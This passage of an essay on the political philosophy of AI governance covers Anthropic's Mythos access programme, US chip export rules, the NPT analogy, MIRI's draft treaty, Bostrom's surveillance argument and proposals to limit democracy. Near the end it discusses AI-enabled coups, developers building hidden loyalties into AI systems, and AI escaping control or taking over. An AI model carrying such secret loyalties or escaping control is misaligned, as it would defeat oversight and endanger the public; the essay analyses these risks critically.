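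Their absence also would not prove that Anthropic favoured allies, because the company might have had security reasons or received no suitable application. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the model to other uses or compel the applicant to hand over access. A Chinese phone maker with 100 million customers would probably fail on these grounds even if Anthropic had no interest in alliances. Applicants from countries that are neither allies nor rivals are therefore a better test of whether Anthropic favoured allies.

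Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many applications it accepts and refuses in each country and industry. It could also let outside reviewers score a sample of applications on how important the software is and how good the applicant's security is, without seeing names, nationalities or how much each applicant spends with Anthropic. If applicants from allied countries succeeded more often than others with the same scores, that would be evidence of favouritism. If big customers were accepted despite low scores, commercial interest would be the better explanation. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind, and such a body could do the scoring.

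The same information would show whether Anthropic applies its own rules evenly. The company says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. But Booz Allen, which does a great deal of work for American defence and intelligence agencies, took part in the early programme. Since December, vetted American public-sector teams have also had access to Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service for work that falls under U.S. arms export regulations. Anthropic may have good reasons for trusting these users, but if it turned down a comparable French or Indian contractor, it would need to explain why that contractor was more dangerous.

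### Depending on a foreign supplier

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to more than 15 countries, which included India according to Business Today. Ten days later the U.S. government barred all foreigners from the newest version. The Indian organisations had done nothing to cause this. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and Dragos, two American companies, kept the older Mythos Preview while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

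Governments that want to avoid this kind of dependence may prefer open-weight models, because foreign officials can't switch off a downloaded copy. Such models are already useful for routine work. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But Anthropic says no other model matches Mythos 5 at the hardest tasks, so a country that relied only on weaker models would be slower to find the most obscure flaws in its software. If somebody published an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, attackers everywhere could use it too.

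A country could use Mythos while it has access, keep an open model in reserve, and train enough people to verify and repair the flaws either model finds. Those people would still be useful if a foreign supplier withdrew.

America's closest partners have tended to ask for better access rather than independence. Trahan wants Western countries to share a set of software tools. David Wroe, who works on AI security at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, says Australia naturally wants to be first in line, but he understands why American companies and officials are careful. Better access would help Australia, but Americans would still decide who gets it.

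### A private company's power over access

If a government decided which hospitals could protect themselves first, political liberals would expect it to justify its choice with public reasons. Rawls did not ask this of private companies. Within the law, a company can normally choose its customers, even for religious or philosophical reasons that others reject.

Anthropic can reasonably say that this freedom should cover Mythos. It developed the model, and it doesn't give orders to anyone it turns away. A duty to serve everybody would also defeat the purpose of the programme, which is to keep the model from attackers.

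But the people who depend on a Kenyan hospital's computers did not choose to have Anthropic decide how safe they would be, so Lowry's point that nobody chooses to be subject to political authority partly applies here. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Until then, an organisation it turned away had few alternatives. The comparison with the fireworks factory also partly holds, because a company that builds a dangerous capability, and perhaps encourages its rivals to catch up, helps create the danger others need protection from.

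The law already limits some businesses' freedom to turn people away. Railways and ferry operators, for example, have often had a duty to carry anyone who pays, partly because travellers may have no other way to make the journey. A comparable law for dangerous AI models could require developers to treat similar applicants alike and explain refusals, without requiring them to admit everyone.

Anthropic proposed a suitable standard when it objected to the June order. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic only partly met this standard when it chose its own partners in April and June, because it described its criteria in general terms and did not identify most of the members. The October rules are much clearer, but they mention no appeal outside the company and allow Anthropic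 to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies.

Giving the decision to a government would not guarantee better treatment. The Commerce Department's order took effect immediately, without a detailed explanation, and cut off defenders along with everybody else. A statute that set out the grounds for restricting a model and let people challenge the decision in court would do more good than simply transferring power from the company to officials. Anthropic says it wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

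The U.S. government helps to review applications for the top tier, so the power is no longer entirely private. On Lowry's broad view of when public reasons are necessary, officials who take part in those reviews should be able to give them. American voters can remove a government that reviews applications badly. But an Indian electricity company that wants to run the most demanding tests on its grid has to satisfy both a foreign company and a foreign government, and its customers have no vote over either. Those customers have a complaint even if neither favours one way of life over another. Giving foreign applicants written reasons and a right of appeal would partly answer it.

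## Treaties and export rules that put countries in classes

Officials who review applications to use Claude Mythos can judge each applicant separately. Treaties and export rules are often cruder, sorting whole countries into classes with different rights. The best-known example is a treaty on nuclear weapons, and people who want international limits on AI often borrow from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) models the preamble of its draft AI treaty on the nuclear one.

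### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and has 191 parties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the class to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from their power stations to bombs, a duty the treaty does not place on the five nuclear-weapon states.

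According to the preamble, reproduced in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* from UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, the reason for the treaty's rules is that a nuclear war would devastate "all mankind" and the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of one. That reason is neutral, but it counts against American and Russian weapons as much as anyone else's, so it cannot explain on its own why five countries may keep theirs.

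The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons because, in practice, nobody could make them disarm in 1968. For everyone else, this was worse than a world without nuclear weapons but probably better than one in which 20 or 30 countries had them. The other members got promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits countries with the technology to help them. Article VI requires all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

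### India's complaint

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, which it never signed. In May 1998 it tested several more. Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended these tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He pointed to the rise of China and continuing strains with Pakistan, and complained that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament. He argued that India had always wanted either global disarmament or equal security for all, while the existing rules approved a few countries' weapons and called on the rest to disarm. He also asked why nuclear deterrence, if it worked in the West, wouldn't work in India.

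Some critics thought this was an excuse. Himal's *India Doomsday Clock* argues that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, and that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the decision to test. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a public "thirst for international recognition". The critics may be right about the motives, but a government's complaint can still be valid when its motives are bad. The motives matter more for working out what would satisfy the government, because a country that wants recognition is unlikely to settle for help with its power stations.

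The usual reply to Singh is that countries without nuclear weapons gain security from the treaty too. Argentina and Brazil, for example, are each safer if the other has no bomb. Thomas Graham led the American effort to extend the treaty in 1995, and Graham and Shaw (1998) write that it became permanent partly because of the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would damage international security.

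This reply is good for most countries but weaker for India. The treaty recognises China's weapons, and Pakistan never signed it, so neither of the neighbours that worried India most would have had to give up anything. Japan is also close to China, but the United States has promised to protect it. Countries with the same duties under the treaty can therefore get very different amounts of security from it.

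### How far the promises were kept

The five nuclear-weapon states have kept the promise of peaceful use better than the promise of disarmament. Canada, Japan and South Korea, for example, have large nuclear power industries and no bombs. Article V also promised everyone the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, but no country ever received any. Few people regret this, because such explosions proved dirty and impractical.

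The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Much of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads and required each to phase out more than 4,000. It is doubtful how much of this we can credit to Article VI, since the Cold War was ending anyway. All five countries still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

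Two later decisions made the bargain look worse for the countries that gave up the bomb. The NPT was originally due to last 25 years, and its members could then have refused to renew it unless the five had disarmed further. They gave up most of that leverage when they extended it indefinitely in 1995. Then in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most of the trade in nuclear technology, agreed to let its members trade with India. India could now buy reactors and fuel for peaceful use while keeping its weapons. A country like Brazil, which had agreed not to build the bomb partly to get that kind of trade, could fairly ask what it had gained by doing so.

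### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, announced a rule in January 2025 that sorted every country into three tiers by how many advanced AI chips its companies could buy. President Biden left office a week later.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
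| 2 | Every country not in another tier, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland and Israel | A quota for each country |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about 20 others | Effectively barred |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the countries in the top and bottom tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries facing quotas at about 120. BIS set each country's quota at 790 million units of processing power for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 15,824 of these units, so a country could import about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and a government could double its country's quota by aligning its export controls and security measures with America's.

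The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced AI models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* justified the controls as necessary for national security and foreign policy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that hostile countries could use AI for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also said the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

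Concern about cyberattacks could be a reason to keep chips from a government that launches them, and perhaps to limit sales to countries where smugglers could easily pass the chips on. It doesn't obviously explain why Portugal, a member of NATO and the European Union, was in a lower tier than Spain. Wanting to keep the industry in America explains quotas much better, because a company that cannot build a large data centre in Lisbon may build one in Texas. This reason is neutral, like Anthropic's appeal to an American lead, but a Portuguese minister has no cause to share it.

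Letting countries double their quotas was a fairer part of the rule, because a government could improve its position by making smuggling less likely. But no Tier 2 country could get into Tier 1 that way. The rule therefore had some of the NPT's rigidity, though BIS could have revised its lists without the consent of every country in the top tier.

### Who can buy chips now

The rule lasted barely four months. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS (2025) objected to the burdens on American companies and the damage to relations with "dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion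 as Biden Exits* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) adds that BIS issued guidance the same day on chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and the risks of using China's own advanced chips.

The older controls stayed in force. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, and the government later extended the requirement to several dozen other countries. Poland, Portugal and India are not among them and no longer face a national quota. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

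The payment is hard to reconcile with a concern for safety, because if an H200 would help the Chinese military, it would help just as much after the Treasury had taken its share. The administration could reply, perhaps correctly, that Chinese firms are less likely to develop good chips of their own if they depend on American ones, but that is mainly an argument about America's lead.

The government has also started to promote exports. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, aims for worldwide adoption of American AI and "continued technological dominance". According to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*, the Commerce Department is preparing a menu of export packages to offer to "allies and partners". So Washington still distinguishes between friends, rivals and everyone else, but now mainly through licences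 and deals instead of a published list. Foreign governments may find this less insulting, but it makes it harder for them to find out where they stand or to object that a similar country got better terms.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-wrote the 2025 book calling for a global ban on advanced AI. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, shows in detail how such a ban might work. They do not think governments are ready to sign it, and they offer its numbers only as guesses.

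The draft forbids all its members to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. The American state laws impose duties only at 100 times that amount. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the draft's limit in mid-2025. Members would need permission to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but could train smaller models freely. They would also have to restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build. Officials could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses they considered safe.

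To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips were. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a monitored facility. A group of 16 H100s, which could stay unregistered, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to need permission by accident, and deliberate cheating would be very slow.

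An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could later admit other countries. A technical body would do the daily work, but either the United States or China could veto its decisions. The draft is stricter than the NPT in some respects and gives ordinary members less say.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Binds everyone except the five nuclear-weapon states | Binds everyone, including the United States and China |
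| Amendments | Need a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and bind only those that ratify them | Take effect once the Executive Council agrees |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the country must give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment |
| Non-members | Cannot import nuclear material without safeguards | Cannot normally import AI chips or the machines to make them |

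Members would normally be free to buy AI chips from each other, but would need the Council's consent to import the machines that make them, because a country could otherwise build a chip industry and then leave the agreement. The rule would also help preserve the positions of the few countries that already have such an industry. Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored facilities in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too if necessary.

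In addition to trade restrictions, the draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" against any country, whether or not it has signed, if there is credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. The member must normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, must not use more force than necessary, and may not annex territory or overthrow the government.

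### Duties, costs and enforcement

These arrangements are unequal in different ways. Some give countries different duties in the text. Others give every country the same duty, but it burdens some more than others. Some let a few countries judge and punish the rest. A reason based on survival may justify one of these inequalities without justifying the others.

Different duties are easiest to defend when they match differences in danger. A country with 100,000 advanced chips poses a risk that a country with ten does not, so inspectors have good reason to visit it more often. The NPT's cut-off date does not track danger. It separates China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, from India, which first tested one in 1974, but a later test does not make a bomb more dangerous. A useful test of such rules is whether a country can change its class by reducing the danger it poses. South Africa dismantled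 its bombs and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state in 1991, but India could not become a recognised nuclear-weapon state however safely it kept its weapons.

MIRI's draft does much better on this test, because it bars every country from building superintelligence. The limit would still burden some countries more than others. American companies would lose their lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and investors would lose a great deal of money. A country with no large developer would lose less today, but it could not catch up while the agreement lasted. Existing models would stay in use, so their owners would keep an advantage that no newcomer could lawfully match by training a comparable model. That advantage is smaller than it seems, because anyone can download many of these models. A neutral survival reason can still support such a limit, unless a different limit would be just as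 safe and burden poor countries less.

The draft's rules on enforcement are much harder to justify. Suppose a Brazilian laboratory wants to train a model of moderate size. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the work after checking the code, and the technical body must pass all the information it receives to both governments. The laboratory would have to trust two foreign powers to keep its secrets, even though their firms are its strongest competitors. Brazil has no such rights over an American laboratory. If Brazil suspects that the United States is cheating, it can ask for a special inspection, but the Council can order one only by consensus, and the United States can block it as a member. The United States can also block a finding that it has broken the agreement or attacked another country without good cause.

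Scher and colleagues have two reasons for giving the Council so much power. One is speed, since a large assembly might still be debating when somebody finished a dangerous model. This neutral reason could justify a small council with the power to act quickly. But it doesn't justify letting members vote on their own cases, since excluding a country from decisions about its own conduct would, if anything, make the Council faster.

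Their other reason is that the agreement must reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", because powerful countries will join only if it suits them. This may well be true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he will return a child only if he is paid, and that the parents should therefore pay. The parents may have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper cannot use the argument to justify himself, because he makes its second premise true. Similarly, Brazil might wisely sign an unequal treaty if the alternative were a race to superintelligence, but the United States and China could not justify their privileges to Brazil by saying that they would otherwise refuse to cooperate.

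### Sharing the benefits

Some proposals offer more to the countries that give something up. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use measures such as export controls to stop non-members from undermining these commitments. The bargain resembles Article IV of the NPT. MIRI's draft would let its members keep using chips and existing models, but it does not oblige rich countries to give poor ones anything more.

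The 1992 UN climate convention gives countries different duties from the start, according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. The NPT did almost the reverse, giving lighter duties to the countries that already had the bomb. The convention's approach is appealing for AI because it would put more of the burden on the countries whose companies create the danger. MIRI's draft does this in one respect, since only Executive Council members pay for its regular budget.

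But AI policy can copy climate policy only so far. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for developed countries. Exempting the others allowed more warming, but every ton that a developed country cut still helped. A single superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone, so a treaty that let poor countries train models of any size could fail completely, and developers would have a strong reason to move there. The main limit on training therefore has to be the same for every country. Other duties can still differ. For example, rich countries could pay for inspections, and poor ones could get longer to comply and have computing power reserved for their hospitals and universities.

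Kyoto also shows that countries given heavier duties may refuse them. The U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that spared developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries kept the principle but each chose its own target. The same compromise would be dangerous for superintelligence, because a country could choose a target that allowed its companies to build one.

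Sharing benefits can address the economic part of a complaint, but probably not the rest. India again provides some evidence. After 2008 it could buy reactors and fuel from abroad, which was most of what the NPT had promised countries without the bomb. It still applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, so that it could help make the rules as well as benefit from them. China has opposed its admission. India may also have had commercial motives, but they can hardly explain everything, because it already had most of the trade.

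A benefit that the giver can take away may even make a country more dependent. When the U.S. government barred foreigners from the newest version of Mythos, organisations that had been promised help with their security lost it overnight. A country whose hospitals relied on borrowed computing power would hesitate to accuse the lender of cheating. Benefit-sharing would be more secure if the treaty fixed each country's entitlement and let a body that no single government controlled decide when to suspend it. Smaller countries would still need some say in setting the limits.

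### Neutrality between peoples

Rawls designed public reason for the citizens of one country, who live under the same government and have little choice about it. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he discussed relations between countries and treated whole peoples as the parties. He rejected a world state and proposed that peoples follow a short list of principles, including one that they "are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them". He also held that liberal peoples must tolerate some nonliberal peoples, provided those peoples are peaceful and respect basic human rights.

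None of these treaties and rules ranks religions or ways of life, so neutrality between conceptions of the good matters less here than whether one people can offer another a reason it could accept as an equal. Survival is easily such a reason, but the wish for American dominance is not, even though it might be an acceptable reason to give American voters when asking them to pay for research. A reason can therefore be public within a country without being public between countries.

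Rawls also asked less of rich countries than many of his readers expected. He thought that well-off peoples must help those too poor to maintain decent institutions, but he rejected a general duty to reduce inequality between countries. On his view, an AI treaty that left Kenya further behind the United States would not be unjust for that reason alone. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, two philosophers influenced by Rawls, disagree, because nobody chooses which country to be born in. Their view raises the question of whether equality should hold between countries or between people. The Diffusion Rule, for example, gave India and Malta the same quota of about 50,000 chips, which is one chip for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 Maltese.

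Rawls accepted one kind of inequality between peoples, because he thought some nuclear weapons were needed to keep aggressive "outlaw states" at bay. But this argument depends on how countries behave, so it gives a peaceful democracy that first tested a bomb in 1974 as good a claim as one that did so in 1945. It would also support tighter chip controls on a government that attacks its neighbours, but it wouldn't justify putting Portugal in a lower tier.

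A country can also decline to sign a treaty, whereas a citizen cannot opt out of the law. The need for consent usually makes unequal treaties easier to defend, since the weaker countries may have judged them worth accepting. This defence works fairly well for the NPT, because members can leave at three months' notice and no amendment binds a country that has not ratified it. It works badly for MIRI's draft, under which even a country that never signed could be attacked. A member could be bound by an amendment it had opposed, and could leave only by giving up its chips.

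Such a country is in much the same position as a citizen, because others claim the right to use force against it whether or not it agrees. By Rawls's own standard, they owe it reasons it could accept. The draft goes partway towards this by requiring any member that takes Protective Actions to publish a statement of their purpose, their targets and the conditions for ending them. But the member may publish the statement after the attack if security requires, and the country under attack has no right to a hearing beforehand.

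## Surveillance, central control and limits on democracy

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let inspectors watch large groups of chips. Some writers have considered watching people instead, putting the most capable AI systems under one project, or giving some citizens more political power than others. Survival is a neutral reason for all of these measures. But they would change who holds power, and people who lose it may be unable to get it back if a measure proves mistaken.

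### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could get rid of all the glass and metal, and several hundred of the world's billions of people would probably destroy a city each, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity.

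Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no global body can reliably settle disputes in which countries' security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

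Different black balls would require different powers. If bombs were easy to make, a state would have to police individuals very closely to stop them from making any. But if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever country attacked first, watching citizens wouldn't help much, and the world would need some authority over states. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could be the second kind of danger, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A few companies with enormous data centres are fairly easy to find without mass surveillance, but that would change if people could run equally dangerous models at home.

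Bostrom illustrates complete surveillance with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

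Bostrom says his hypothesis gives us only a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global government, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He does not judge whether these measures would be good on balance. He warns that despots could use a surveillance system to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. A world government would also be a single point of failure, since whoever captured it might never allow a better system to replace it. He suggests designing any surveillance system so that several independent bodies must agree before it can operate, and starting with narrower precautions, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories.

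Even so, Bostrom takes the case for surveillance seriously. A government might have only days between learning of a black ball and the first attack, but a surveillance system would take years to build. The government might therefore have to build the system early and leave it switched off, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks the added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He says the strength of this reason for building the system is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It must also depend on how likely the system is to stop the attack, which is hard to judge for a weapon nobody has invented.

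### An argument against requiring democracy

Rawls's original position is a thought experiment about choosing principles of justice. The parties, who represent citizens, do not know those citizens' wealth, talents, religion or generation, but they know general facts about politics and psychology. Rawls argued that they would put equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains. One of these liberties is equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office.

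In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue in five steps that the parties have reason to drop this one liberty from the requirements of justice.

1. The parties must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. No generation would want earlier ones to have left it with a high risk of extinction or permanent tyranny.
3. Known facts about voters and politicians give the parties reason to doubt that democracy always minimises this risk.
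4. Some liberal but undemocratic system might do better, and nobody can find out without trying it.
5. The parties therefore have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

For the second step, on the stakes, Porter and Gibbons cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, and say the argument would still work if the true figure were ten times lower. They appeal to Rawls's view that citizens have a basic interest in developing a sense of justice and pursuing their own conception of the good, rather than to the total happiness of future people. Citizens can do neither if they are dead or permanently oppressed, so the reason for preventing catastrophe is neutral. Rawls also held that meeting people's basic needs comes before even the basic liberties.

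The third and fourth steps concern uncertainty. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little incentive to study politics or correct their own biases. Politicians prefer policies that bring benefits before the next election. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man who must bet on several horse races without time to study the horses, and who sees one limp past with three legs in casts. The others might be in worse condition, but he has no particular reason to think so.

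Porter and Gibbons call their alternative "political experimentalism". It would permit, for example, epistocracy, which gives better-informed citizens more political power, and lottocracy, which chooses legislators at random. Every permitted system would have to meet Rawls's other requirements, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that any of these systems would be safer. They also set aside Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect, so they conclude only that the parties have a significant reason to stop requiring equal political liberty, and that other reasons might outweigh this one.

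### Is doubt enough?

Rawls thought a society could make a basic liberty unequal only if the people with less of it benefited and would accept the inequality in return for better protection of their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons think their proposal plausibly passes this test, because a catastrophe would destroy every liberty at once. But doubts about democracy are not evidence that another system would protect people better. A woman who loses her vote under an epistocracy could fairly say she has lost something definite in return for protection that is only possible. The argument is a stronger reason for philosophers not to rule out every alternative in advance than for any country to adopt one.

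The experiments could also be dangerous, because a country that takes away votes may make tyranny more likely, and Porter and Gibbons count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Voters can end an experiment that goes badly, but people without votes may have to hope that their rulers will end it. Unlike the man at the racecourse, who can bet differently after a loss, a country may not get a second chance. Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls's other principles would still forbid political inequalities that harm anyone. But someone has to enforce those principles, and voting is one of the main ways citizens do so.

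The same reasoning threatens other liberties. Free speech could spread instructions for a terrible weapon, so we can doubt that it always minimises existential risk. Porter and Gibbons accept that the parties may have reason to reject other requirements if those also hinder safety. To many readers, this will suggest that doubt alone is too weak a reason to remove a basic liberty.

The evidence on how democracies handle catastrophic risk is mixed. Porter and Gibbons point to their poor response to COVID-19. They also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who found that democracies have a better environmental record at most on local problems and ones that are technically easy to solve. But in the 1990s the U.S. Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and NASA had done so by about 2011, even though the danger from asteroids is remote, improbable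 and technical, all features that Porter and Gibbons expect voters to neglect. The search was cheap and hurt no powerful industry, so it is weaker evidence on whether democracies would accept an expensive pause in AI development.

Governments that don't face elections have often handled danger worse. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the leak until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Porter and Gibbons reply that authoritarian states tell us little about liberal non-democracies. That is fair, but hardly any modern liberal non-democracies exist, so there is little evidence in their favour either.

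Reforms that keep elections might achieve much of the same safety. Porter and Gibbons discuss several, including constitutional protection for future generations and an extra legislative chamber of randomly chosen citizens. They doubt that such reforms would always minimise the risk, but a reform that falls short of that can still be better than taking away votes. A legislature chosen entirely by lot would be undemocratic under their definition of democracy, which is roughly equal and universal suffrage, but it would still give every citizen the same chance of a seat. An epistocracy, by contrast, treats some citizens' judgment as counting for less.

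### Putting advanced AI in a single project

Some people who worry about a race to superintelligence want to replace the competing developers with one project, run by a government or a group of governments. With no rival close behind, its managers could delay a launch until safety tests were finished. Inspectors would have only one organisation to watch, and thieves would have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from. The argument is weaker for a project run by one country, because other governments might respond by racing harder.

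A single project would also put enormous power in the hands of a few people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

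*AI-enabled coups* points out that today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to obey. AI systems could replace many of these people. Developers could make the systems loyal to one leader, or give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. A few officials could also keep exclusive access to the systems that are best at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

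Davidson and colleagues treat concentration as a risk factor, both between projects and within the leading ones. A single project maximises concentration between projects by design. Their remedies include sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Someone who cared only about accidents might instead recommend limiting access to fewer stakeholders and buying from fewer suppliers.

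Suppose, using invented numbers, that competing developers would run a 10% risk of an AI system escaping control and a 1% risk of a coup. Replacing them with a single secretive project would lower the first risk to 6% but raise the second to 4%. The total would fall only from 11% to 10%, so someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction would have little reason to support the project. If legislators, judges and outside experts could inspect the project and use its systems, the risk of escape would rise to 7% because more people would have access, but the risk of a coup would fall to 2%. The total would then be 9%, so the best arrangement may be one that looks less safe to engineers who consider only the risk of escape.

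The two risks may also be connected. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that a human plotter would make it easier for a misaligned AI, one with harmful goals, to take over. To seize power, the plotter would have to trust AI systems and could not easily use other people to control those systems.

### The case for keeping liberal institutions

In *Liberalism Forever*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib defend democracy against this line of thought. They argue that markets and democratic government will remain the best institutions even in a distant future full of advanced AI. They compare today's longtermists to Karl Marx, who noticed real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states.

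One of their arguments bears directly on Porter and Gibbons's complaint about politicians. A dictator can stay in power by giving money and privileges to a few supporters, but a democratic leader needs the support of roughly half the voters. Bribing that many people individually would cost more than providing public goods that benefit everyone, such as protection from a catastrophe. On this account, however, leaders will provide that protection only if voters notice it and care about it, and it is hard for voters to notice that a disaster was prevented.

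Another argument is that democracies can correct their mistakes. Voters can remove the people in charge when they see things going badly, even if they didn't know the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, because policies will be more uncertain and rulers may live much longer. The argument works well for mistakes like a bad surveillance law or a pause that lasts too long, but not for one that kills everyone, because no voters would be left to correct it. Democracies would have to prevent that kind of mistake by learning from smaller accidents or from experts who predict larger ones.

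Goldstein and Salib are also sceptical that any one institution will gain permanent control, since democratic rights and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent it. They do not see why people in a free society would agree to hand over so much power. Bostrom's hypothesis suggests that people might do so out of fear. He thinks the public would probably support a system of total surveillance after a few cities had been destroyed. The coup scenarios are a further problem for Goldstein and Salib's argument, because they do not depend on public agreement.

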